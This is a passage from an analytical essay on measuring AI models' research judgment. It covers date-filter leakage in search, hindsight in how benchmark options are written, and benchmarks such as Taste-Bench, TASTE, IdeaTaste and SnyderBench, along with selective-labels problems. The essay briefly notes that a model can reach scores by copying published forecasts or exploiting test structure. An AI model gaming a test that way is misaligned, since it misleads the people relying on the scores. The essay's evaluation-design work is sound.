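A model with a search tool can find an answer that it never learned in training. Restricting searches to pages dated before the decision does not reliably prevent this, because Paleka and colleagues found that date filters let later information through. Websites update pages without changing the date, and an old article may carry a sidebar of current headlines. One page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

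Even when old pages are correctly dated, their ranking can reveal the outcome, because today's search engine ranks them by how important they seem now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. If Ines's fungus later became famous, a search for seedling deaths would put the few early papers on it at the top. Using a simple word-matching search on a fixed archive with reliable dates avoids most of this problem but gives worse results.

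The effect may be small in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results contained some later information, and reports finding no material effect on the scores. But a model working on a research question may read many pages. If leaks occur independently at that rate, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 50 results contains later information.

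### Who writes up the options

Somebody has to write the multiple-choice questions from the notebook. A writer who knows about the fungus will tend to mention the damp weather and the musty smell and leave out the new fertiliser. This selection of details points to the answer even if every sentence is true and contains no later information.

The best measurement of this effect comes from medicine. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) compared versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases. Four models named the right diagnosis group 25.4% of the time when they saw only what the hospital had recorded about each patient on arrival. They reached 39.7% when they saw the kind of summary benchmarks use, which was written from notes made after the diagnosis. Rewriting the arrival record in the same narrative style added only 1.5 points, so style explains little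 of the difference.

Removing the names of diagnoses did not change the 14-point gap, because the summaries still contained symptoms and synonyms that indicated the diagnosis. Part of the gap is not due to hindsight, because the arrival records lacked the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

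The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues compare a test on past events to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller could not yet grade the prediction. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Research tests can have it too. If the tester includes only cases in which someone eventually found the cause, a model that recognises the test can rule out "stop looking" without thinking about the seedlings.

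Human experts in the comparison need the same protection. Those who answer years later may know the result or the usual fate of such ideas, and a researcher who explains an old choice from memory will give reasons influenced by what happened next. It is safer to use the choice recorded at the time. Information can also leak from the humans to the model. Paleka and colleagues point out that people often publish forecasts on the questions used in tests, so a model may match human performance by copying those forecasts. Similarly, a model that has read Ines's blog can repeat her plan.

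### Taste-Bench

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Taste-Bench, a test that takes all its labels from outcomes. It is separate from TASTE, a benchmark of research proposals. Taste-Bench consists of 502 forks from the work logs of AI agents, 390 in software engineering and 112 in machine-learning research. At each fork, the tested model reads the task and the log up to that point, then chooses between two next steps.

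In 172 of the forks, two attempts at the same task went in different directions and one ended better. The other 330 are detours, where a single agent took one direction, ran into a failure and then completed the task another way. GPT-5.6 Sol read the full logs, including the outcomes, to find the forks and write the options. It was instructed to use neutral, parallel wording and to reject any case where nobody could have named the better option before seeing the failure.

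Of 4,657 candidate forks, 1,809 met these requirements. Four other models then tried to pick the better option from the wording alone, without seeing the task or the log. Pan and colleagues dropped every question that all four got right, which left 729. They then showed the same four models the complete record, including the results, and kept the 502 questions on which all four agreed with the label.

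Pan and colleagues' results for engineering forks taken from parallel attempts show why the filter on wording was needed. Before filtering, the four models picked the winner from the wording alone 76% to 86% of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect general engineering knowledge, but it also suggests that a writer who knows the outcome reveals it even under strict instructions. Among the questions that survived, the rates were 35% to 64%. This drop overstates how clean the questions are, because the filter removed questions that these same four models had answered correctly. Another model could still pick up cues that they missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the options, also got the best score.

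That score was 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%, among 14 models. Pan and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, but one that guessed and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. Reversing the order changed GPT-5.6 Sol's answer on only 54 questions. Of the 448 it answered consistently, it got 292 right, or 65%, where chance is 50%.

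GPT-5.5 could also have trained on the agent logs behind the research forks, outcomes included. METR released those logs publicly in October 2025, and Zhang and Stadie give the model's cut-off as December 2025. The engineering logs are safer because Pan and colleagues produced them between April and July 2026.

Accuracy fell steeply as the deciding evidence lay further ahead:

| What an observer needs to see to justify the better option | Questions | Mean accuracy of 14 models |
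|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the log | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints in the log, taken together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

More thinking did not help. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting changed its accuracy by −0.2 points.

Pan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to foresee later work. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 assigned the four levels after being told which option was right. It could easily find support in the log when the evidence there favored the right option, but when the evidence favored the wrong one, it would tend to classify the question as one that only later work could settle. The last row may therefore have collected the cases in which the option that looked worse turned out to be right.

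GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this reading. It scored 21.7% in the last row, or 15 questions out of 69. If reordering the options changed its answer about as often there as elsewhere, it consistently chose the losing option on about 47 of the other 54. A model that merely lacked information would have consistently chosen the losing option about as often as the winning one.

### A mistake or bad luck

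One of the research forks shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from bad luck. An agent had to repair a language model with corrupted word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word. It noticed that these numbers were unusually small. It could either retrain the embeddings or try multiplying them by various factors. Retraining reduced the model's error to 7.38, while the best rescaling left it at 10.15, so retraining is the correct answer. But the agent had just found evidence that the numbers had shrunk, and rescaling was a direct way to test that idea, so a supervisor could reasonably have approved it.

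The filters caught some such cases. In one rejected question, an agent had two methods, with success rates of 80% and 43% on a sample. The label favoured the weaker method because the stronger one later ran out of time on the full task, although the instructions had mentioned no time limit. The four models did not confirm that label. However, they were asked which option had produced the better outcome, so a question that marked a sensible choice as wrong would still pass if the record clearly showed that the choice had turned out badly.

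Pan and colleagues also asked two people to review 100 questions. The reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments in which they had a clear preference. But they made these judgments after reading how both options had turned out, when hindsight and outcome bias would push them towards the label. They had also recorded a choice before seeing the outcomes, but Pan and colleagues do not report how often those choices were right. Those figures would have provided a human baseline for the models, and comparing the two rounds would have shown how much the reviewers' views depended on knowing the outcomes.

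Luck also limits the score that perfect judgment could reach. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the tester keeps only pairs of attempts in which exactly one succeeded. The better direction succeeds and the worse one fails with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The better direction therefore wins in 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the pairs kept. If every pair in the test were like this, someone who always knew the better direction would score 69%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 65% would be close to the maximum.

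Outcome labels are still useful over many decisions, because luck that affects both options equally averages out and the advantage from foresight remains. Suppose Ines picks the option with the better result 60% of the time and a colleague with no foresight does so 50% of the time. After 25 decisions each, the colleague has about a 28% chance of doing at least as well as Ines. After 400, the chance is below 1%. Outcome labels also don't rely on experts, who may share mistaken ideas about what will work.

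The averaging fails when luck consistently favors one kind of direction. If agents regularly run out of time on the slower of two directions, the faster one will keep winning however many forks are added. A tester can reduce the role of luck in a single label by running both options several times, but this takes more compute.

Pan and colleagues have some practical evidence that their labels reflect more than luck. They trained a smaller model on the engineering forks, and its accuracy on forks from unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then gave the model's advice to an agent working on 41 tasks that the model had not trained on. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct. The advice came in notes that also described the difficult points in each task, based on earlier attempts at it, and those descriptions may explain part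 of the gain. Pan and colleagues could have measured that part by also testing notes that recommended an option at random.

### Checks a tester can run

A tester can measure how much knowing the ending affects judges by having some read each case only up to the decision and others read it to the end. If the model wins 51% of the comparisons without the ending and 62% with it, the tester should report both figures and the 11-point gap. The gap isn't necessarily all bias, because the ending may reveal a fact that a good adviser would have suspected. To isolate outcome bias, the tester can borrow Nakayashiki's design and show the same decision with a good ending to some judges and a bad one to others, so that any difference in the decision's grade comes from the ending.

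Judges' explanations can also reveal hindsight. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, gives each piece of evidence a random four-character code. If a system cites the code of an item that was not yet available at the time of the decision, it must have seen that item. The method misses uncited use of later evidence, which Li and colleagues found to be common.

The judges should come from a different model family than the models they compare, and ideally from several. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding judges helps. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but 72% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The same study found that one of its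 stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so judges should see each pair in both orders.

Each judge should also work without seeing anyone else's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores swayed AI judges, and that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case tested.

Someone who does not know the result should write the options, using only the notebook entries from before the decision. When that is impossible because the case was found through its outcome, the tester can also give every model the options without the history. A model that beats chance on this version is using general knowledge or cues in the wording, so its score on the full question should be compared with its score without the history instead of with 50%.

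Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cut-off is useful only with a baseline. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden drop at the cut-off, because memorised answers stop there while legitimate knowledge fades gradually. On dated programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had a success rate about 9 percentage points higher just before their own cut-offs than just after, relative to other models, and showed no significant jump at other dates. The alternative is to subtract the change in a control model that could not have learned the answers. The control can be less accurate overall than the tested model, but legitimate recent knowledge must help both to the same extent. If the control is too weak to benefit from that knowledge, the tested model will appear to have memorised answers even when it has not.

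Both methods need many cases. With 60 decisions on each side of the cut-off, a test would reliably detect only a jump of about 26 points or more, which is far larger than most of the differences between models and experts. A small test that finds no jump is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Testers with few cases would do better to use decisions whose results appeared after the model's release, or to register the model's choices before the results exist.

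## What counts as the better direction

A win rate can be misleading even when the tester samples decisions fairly and hides their outcomes, if the label marks the wrong choice as better. Suppose Ines has to choose between spending a year on the seedling fungus or on storage rot. A panel of plant pathologists might prefer the fungus because the experiments are cleaner. Storage rot might get more citations because more laboratories work on it. If most of her field then spends the year on a new tomato virus, a test that scores agreement with the field would count both choices as wrong.

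Testers have used all three labels, and some have asked graders to compare models' proposals directly with published work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead uses benchmark results, which exist only for experiments that somebody has run.

### Expert preference

TASTE takes its labels from expert preferences. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to those proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 of the questions. Ten AI-safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them read the three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

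The label for each pair of proposals comes from one researcher's revised scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if confidence was strong and the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Without the filters, the researchers' first scores matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Requiring the two-point gap had a larger effect, raising agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions.

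The human agreement rate for the finished benchmark is an estimate, because no second researcher had scored both proposals in many of the pairs. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues therefore randomly picked the score of one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Every other model they tested scored within the range that guessing could produce.

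Transcripts of the discussions help explain what goes into such a label. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one was unaware of earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. An experiment might settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. No experiment can settle the 21% that arose because the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

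The way the team produced the proposals probably made the test harder for models than for people. Opus 4.6 graded the drafts, and only those that did well over several rounds reached the researchers. This filtering would have removed most of the differences in quality that Opus 4.6 could detect, but not those that only people noticed. The test would also be harder for any model that judges proposals similarly to Opus 4.6.

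Much of Fable 5's shortfall also comes from a small part of the test. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy come from the same runs, it matched only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would match about 9. Under the rubric, researchers were not meant to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same rubric but still weighted this heavily, and hiding the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. A research manager could correct this fault by changing the prompt, so it is weak evidence that the models cannot recognise promising research.

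A common objection is that neither side spent enough time or effort to form a considered opinion. The schedule gave each researcher 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The models typically wrote a few hundred to a few thousand tokens per answer. Someone committing two people to four months of work would first read the earlier papers and ask colleagues. More effort helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its low reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently. The result is best read as a comparison of quick opinions, from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague and models that had each worked alone.

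Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the benchmark in November and found two newer models near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra below it. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly above or below 50% is consistent with guessing. To score far below 40%, a model would have to detect the features researchers care about and weigh them the other way, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the same-question pairs.

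### What agreement with imperfect labels can reveal

Expert labels contain mistakes, so a model can lose points for being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the label identifies it with probability *a*. A second judge identifies it with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

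With labels that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives these scores:

| Who answers | How often they are right | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Another expert as good as the labeller | 80% | 68% |
| A better model | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 80% |

A model that scores 74% on this test has beaten the experts, although it disagrees with about a quarter of their labels. A reader who takes 100% as the target would think it mediocre. Differences between models also look smaller than they are, because every 10 points of real accuracy add only 6 points of agreement with the labels.

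The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. If the labellers and the other researchers in TASTE were equally accurate, their 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. Fable 5's 60% agreement would then mean that it was right about 64% of the time, or between 50% and 77% with its margin of error. TASTE's labels are probably more accurate than the other researchers' scores, because only the labels had to pass the filters. If the labels were right 95% of the time, the other researchers would be right 80% of the time and Fable 5 about 61%. The other researchers are more accurate than Fable 5 in both cases, because whoever agrees with the labels more often is more accurate, as long as the labels are better than chance and mistakes are independent.

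Independence is a strong assumption, because experts in one field read the same papers and learn from the same people. Suppose that in 20% of pairs of proposals a fashionable belief leads every expert to choose the worse one, and that on the remaining pairs each expert is independently right 95% of the time. Each expert is right on 76% of all pairs, but any two experts agree on 92%. A perfect model would agree with each expert on only 76%, so a tester who scored by agreement would conclude that the model trails the experts by 16 points.

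Shared mistakes can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a model has learned the same fashionable belief from its training data and is right on 70% of the other pairs. It is right on only 56% of all pairs but scores 74%, nearly as high as the perfect model.

Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these cases from skill. A tester can reduce the problem by recruiting labellers who trained in different places and hold different views. The ten labellers in TASTE came from two organisations, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers' views may not be representative. The tester can also give outsiders the pairs on which the model and the label disagree, mixed with some on which they agree, and ask them to judge each pair afresh. If the outsiders side with the model more often than with the label, the experts' agreement was partly shared error.

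### Citations and journal decisions

Citations offer a label that does not depend on a small panel. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper receives citations. They had models rank summarised papers in pairs and found frontier models "quite bad at predicting citation velocity". They concluded that the models lacked superhuman research taste, but also suspected that citations were a flawed proxy. If they are right, the low scores are weaker evidence about taste, because a model with excellent judgment would also score badly if citations mostly reflected something else.

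Citations depend partly on the authors' fame. Suppose the logarithm of a paper's citations is the sum of its value, its authors' fame and luck, three independent, normally distributed quantities with equal variance. A judge who knew only the value of each paper in a random pair would pick the more cited one 70% of the time. So would a judge who knew only how famous the authors were and had read neither paper. A judge who knew both value and fame would be right 80% of the time. Removing the authors' names from the summaries doesn't solve this, since fame has already affected the citation counts that determine which paper is labelled better.

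Average citations per paper depend more on a field's growth than on its size, because a larger field produces more citations but also has more papers to share them. Suppose every paper cites 20 papers from the previous year in its own field. The average paper then receives 20 citations the year after publication if the field's size is constant, and 40 if the field doubles every year. A model could therefore predict many citation labels just by recognising which topic is growing. Size still affects the extremes, since only a large field can produce thousands of citations for one paper.

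Tong, Li and colleagues deal with part of this problem in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) by training a model on pairs of papers, one with a high citation count and one with a low count, matched by field and date. The matching removes most of the advantage of working in a growing field or having had longer to collect citations. Fame and fashions within a field still affect the counts, such as a sudden interest in one fungus among tomato disease researchers.

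It is hard to say whether predicting fashion should count as judging research directions well. Foreseeing which topics other researchers will take up is a skill, and work that many people build on is often useful. But a topic can also become popular because its data are free or its methods are easy. Citation velocity favors work that is taken up quickly, so it undervalues work that few people read for the first ten years. Citations also depend on a paper's results as well as its direction. If a researcher tests a sensible idea and finds nothing, she may never publish, and the direction then receives no citations.

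Journal decisions avoid the wait for citations but have similar faults. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (2026) tested how well models and expert panels could sort management research pitches into four tiers based on journals' decisions. It reported 59% accuracy for its best model and 42% for the expert panels. Guessing would score 25%.

The model had an advantage because its developers had trained it on the journals' past decisions. An experienced editor may believe that a journal undervalues careful replications and place one in a higher tier than it reached. That placement counts as an error because it differs from the label. A model that had learned the journal's preferences, including its mistaken ones, would avoid this error. The result is good evidence that a model can learn what journals publish, which would help an author decide where to submit, but it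 is weaker evidence that the model recognises better research.

To separate the two, a tester could give the experts time to study past decisions from the same journals before they sort the pitches. If the experts' score rose towards 59%, most of the model's lead would have come from knowing the journals. Even so, no one can predict the decisions perfectly from a pitch, because editors saw the finished manuscript with its results and the reviewers who advised them often disagree.

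### What researchers went on to publish

A field's later papers show which directions its researchers chose. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals written by six models with the papers that people published in four areas of AI research between January and August 2026. The models wrote their proposals, in sets of 300, after searching the literature of those areas as it stood at the end of 2025.

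A language model reduced each document to five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For every 2026 paper, a search found the five most similar proposals, and a second model checked whether any of these proposals matched the paper on each part. A match on a part that rarely matched, such as the research plan, counted for more. Zhong and colleagues set the human level by comparing each 2026 paper with the others in the same way.

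The 2026 papers matched only about 12% of one another's weighted content, and the models averaged 18% of that human level, or about 2%. Researchers in the same field rarely publish the same idea, so a test based on exact overlap finds few matches.

The human level also benefits from information the models lacked. A researcher who finished a paper in July 2026 had probably read some of that spring's papers, while the models saw nothing later than 2025. Some of the overlap between the human papers may therefore come from people reacting to the same recent work. There were also more human papers to match against, with 5,188 in machine-learning systems alone. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged two models' sets of proposals to the size of the human ones, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so pool size explains little of the gap.

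Exposure to the 2026 papers during training does not seem to have helped the models. The four newer models, which might have seen some of the papers, reached 14% of the human level, while the two trained before 2026 reached about 26%.

Matching a model's proposals to the field's papers cannot establish that the model has better judgment than the field. Suppose researchers write 60 of their 100 papers on good directions and 40 on poor ones. A model that copies all 100 scores 100%. A model that finds the same 60 good directions but replaces the 40 poor ones with better ideas that nobody has tried scores 60%. If a model exceeded the human level, its proposals would resemble the field's papers more closely than those papers resemble one another, which could be a sign of conformity. A low score can show that a model's choices are unusual, but not whether they are worse.

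One case from the study concerned large networks that have many components but use only a few at a time, and so lose time fetching the ones they need. A 2026 paper describes retraining the part that picks components so that it favours recently used ones. One of the AI models proposed leaving the network unchanged, predicting which components it would need and fetching them early. The judge counted this as a match on the problem and a miss on the approach. Both approaches are reasonable ways to save time, and the miss is not evidence that early fetching would work less well.

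In *IdeaTaste*, eleven experienced reviewers scored 192 documents from 0 to 100. Half were proposals and half were 2026 papers, and the reviewers didn't know which were which. The table shows their overall ratings alongside each model's matching score, averaged over the four areas, in the version of the test where models could read one another's proposals.

| Source of the documents | Ideas matched | Reviewers' overall rating |
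|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

Ranking the six models by how many ideas they matched nearly reverses the reviewers' order. Each model's rating is based on only 16 proposals, so the smaller differences could be noise, but Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas and got by far the worst reviews. A vague proposal may match many papers on problem and motivation because it could describe any of them.

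Zhong and colleagues used the reviews mainly to test whether proposals that matched no paper were overlooked opportunities, and concluded that they were weaker directions. Reviewers scored the unmatched proposals lower on expected success, at 46.6 compared with 54.2 for the matched ones, and also thought them less feasible. But the overall ratings were almost equal, at 37.9 and 39.2. The reviews therefore provide no evidence that the unmatched proposals were better on average, a question the matching score alone could not settle. They support the stronger claim, that departing from what people did is a sign of poor taste, only for the chance of success.

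The comparison with human papers also favours the humans. The papers scored 70.7 for expected success and the proposals 50.4, while the gap in presentation was only about 4 points. But most of the papers probably described approaches that had already worked, so Ines's abandoned plans would have been a fairer match for a model's untested ones. The reviewers could also often tell the two apart, labelling 86% of the proposals as AI-written but 39% of the papers, and a reviewer may give a lower score to work they suspect is AI-written.

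The averages also hide some strong proposals. Among the documents with no counterpart, one reviewer gave a Claude Haiku 4.5 proposal 75 overall and thought a human had written it. Another document in this group, a published paper, got 25, and its reviewer thought an AI had written it. Single reviews are noisy, but a laboratory that can pick the best of several hundred proposals cares more about the strongest ones than about the average.

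### Blind comparison with published work

Graders can also say whether they prefer a model's proposal or a published study, so the model gets credit for a good idea that nobody has had before. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, built such a test, SnyderBench, around the political scientist James Snyder. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. Each model tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals.

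The graders were AI models and PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They saw a model's proposal beside a condensed version of one of his highly cited papers, without being told which was which. For design, they chose the study that would answer its own question more convincingly. For the question, they chose the study that would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

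The models improved greatly on design. GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all of the frontier models beat the published designs more often than not, though most still lost on the choice of question. Early models tended to propose simple comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that had not, even though the two groups may differ in many other ways. The later models looked for natural experiments, in which some outside event divides similar people or places almost at random.

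Some of the gain in design may come from how the comparison was set up. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and a recent model has been trained on much of what economists and political scientists have since learned about natural experiments. It could beat a design from the 1990s without being able to beat the one Snyder would choose now. Hall and Myers say they would love to test the models against ideas he has not yet published, which would remove this advantage. A published design also had to use data the author could obtain, while a model can propose an ideal natural experiment without anyone checking that the records exist.

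Selection works against the models, because each of their proposals competes with one of the most successful papers of a long career. This disadvantage applies equally to the question and the design, so the models' success on design is more impressive, and their failure on questions is weaker evidence against them.

The result on questions has a further problem, because the human graders did not agree about which questions were better. If they had chosen at random, the models would be expected to win half of the comparisons. But graders can favor one side overall without agreeing on particular pairs. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question 70% of the time, with no shared view about which of the models' questions are the exceptions. The models then win only 30% of the comparisons, and two graders agree on 58% of the pairs, which is the rate expected by chance given that preference. Such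 labels can show that graders preferred one group of questions to the other, but not which questions within either group are good, so nobody could use them to teach a model which of its own questions to pursue.

Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a question may be partly "relational", meaning that people value it because a human asked it. This can happen in ordinary academic life, where a famous name attracts attention to a problem. It is less likely here, because the graders did not know who had written what and could have favoured the human only by guessing correctly. The condensed papers may have sounded more like research that a political scientist would take seriously, or their questions may have been better.

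Before involving any model, a tester can find out how much such labels can measure by having the graders compare pairs of published questions, including some pairs in which one question is clearly trivial. If the graders agree only on the pairs with a trivial question, the test can detect bad questions but cannot rank good ones. If they do no better than chance even on those pairs, the tester cannot use the scores for choice of question to distinguish a model with excellent judgment from one with none.

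## Finding out what the untried direction would have produced

Labeling a decision by its outcome requires a result for both options, but most research records contain a result for only one. Suppose a model is given a hundred decisions from Ines's notebook and picks the same option as she did in 60 of them. Those 60 can't show which of the two chooses better, because the same choice would have led to the same result. The other 40 could, but the notebook contains only the results of the options Ines chose.

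Outcomes exist only for the options that earlier decision makers chose, which is known as the selective labels problem. Testers can deal with it by running every option, choosing at random which one to run, or finding old records in which several options happened to be run. Running every option gives the strongest evidence but usually costs the most.

### The bail study

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, sets out the problem using bail decisions. Records show whether defendants released before trial came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. If a model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can tell whether the model was right.

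The study offers a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and a strict one releases 60. The tester has the model pick the 30 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and counts them as jailed. That leaves 60 people, as many as the strict judge released, whose outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them. If 6 of these 60 missed their court date, compared with 9 of the strict judge's 60, the model did better at the same release rate.

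We learn nothing from this comparison about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The lenient judge may also have noticed something in court that isn't in the records, and the model would then get credit for the judge's insight.

A research organisation could copy the method if proposed pilot experiments reached two managers at random, and one approved nine out of ten while the other approved six out of ten. In practice, people would soon learn to take their doubtful ideas to the more generous manager. Contraction suits decisions to run or drop a single proposal better than choices between two. Ines could not use it to learn what a salt test would have shown if everybody in her position cultured the roots.

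Selective labels also affect what a model learns from past projects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes predicts what happens in cases that a person had already judged promising. Suppose Ines tried fungicide only when the soil smelled musty, and it worked 80% of the time. If she never wrote down the smell, a model trained on her notebook will predict an 80% success rate in any greenhouse.

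### Running every option

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas from both people and an AI system. The ideas came from an earlier study, where expert reviewers had rated the AI system's proposals higher than the people's. All the ideas, human and AI, were for ways of prompting language models and were meant to take no more than three months to carry out.

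Each of the 43 researchers named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen got a human idea, and 24 got one from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing the idea's origin. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers did the work.

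| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas went from leading by 0.8 points overall to trailing by 0.6, and their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The deficit is less certain, because it was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. It was significant, except on novelty, when they treated all 181 reviews as independent, but reviews of the same project all depend on how well that project happened to turn out. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

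One reason is that readers of a proposal often assume it will work. Under one AI proposal, native speakers of several languages would rate the results, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper named that as a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

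Ideas' scores before the work was done mostly correlated only weakly with their scores afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This is another reason to doubt labels like those in TASTE, which come from experts reading proposals.

Si and colleagues compared two groups of ideas, so their study does not measure how well anybody chooses between options at a decision point. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their agent improved machine-learning programs step by step, writing 15 candidates for each new version. As a benchmark, they ran all the candidates at every step and kept the one that scored best on validation data, which is set aside for checking progress. This gave a final score of 0.748 on a scale where 1 matches the best published results, compared with 0.684 for picking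 a candidate at random.

The gap between those two numbers is the most that better choices could gain over random choice. A model that read the candidates and earlier results reached 0.711, or 42% of that possible gain. When the model could also run small pilot experiments, it reached 0.729, or 70%. These percentages also reflect how much the model's choices improved the outcome, whereas a win rate measures only how often it chose better. But Foster and colleagues compared the model with random choice, so their result does not show whether it chooses better than an expert.

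Even when a tester runs every option, the result depends on who carries it out. In the prompting study, reviewers rated the work on AI ideas and human ideas about equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. But researchers with AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, while those with human ideas spent 113, and it is hard to know whether the AI ideas needed less work or the researchers put less work into them. Another 23 recruits never finished. Si and colleagues attribute one of those cases to a vague idea and the rest to personal reasons, but someone whose project was going badly might also give a personal reason.

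A failed automated test can reflect bad code rather than a bad idea. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them. On a task about training a model to reason mathematically, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Scoring failed runs as bad ideas would have penalized ideas for coding errors. Leaving out the failed runs would also skew the sample, because ambitious ideas are harder to code and would drop out more often.

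Repeating each option with different teams reduces this problem. Suppose one idea is truly one point better than another, and the team and luck together add random variation with a standard deviation of one point to each team's result. The better idea then scores higher 76% of the time with one team per idea and 92% of the time with four.

Assigning more researchers to each idea raises the cost proportionally. Si and colleagues assigned one researcher to each of their 43 projects, and at the rates they paid, the projects and reviews cost about $120,000, excluding computing. Four researchers per idea would have cost nearly half a million dollars.

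### Letting chance pick the option

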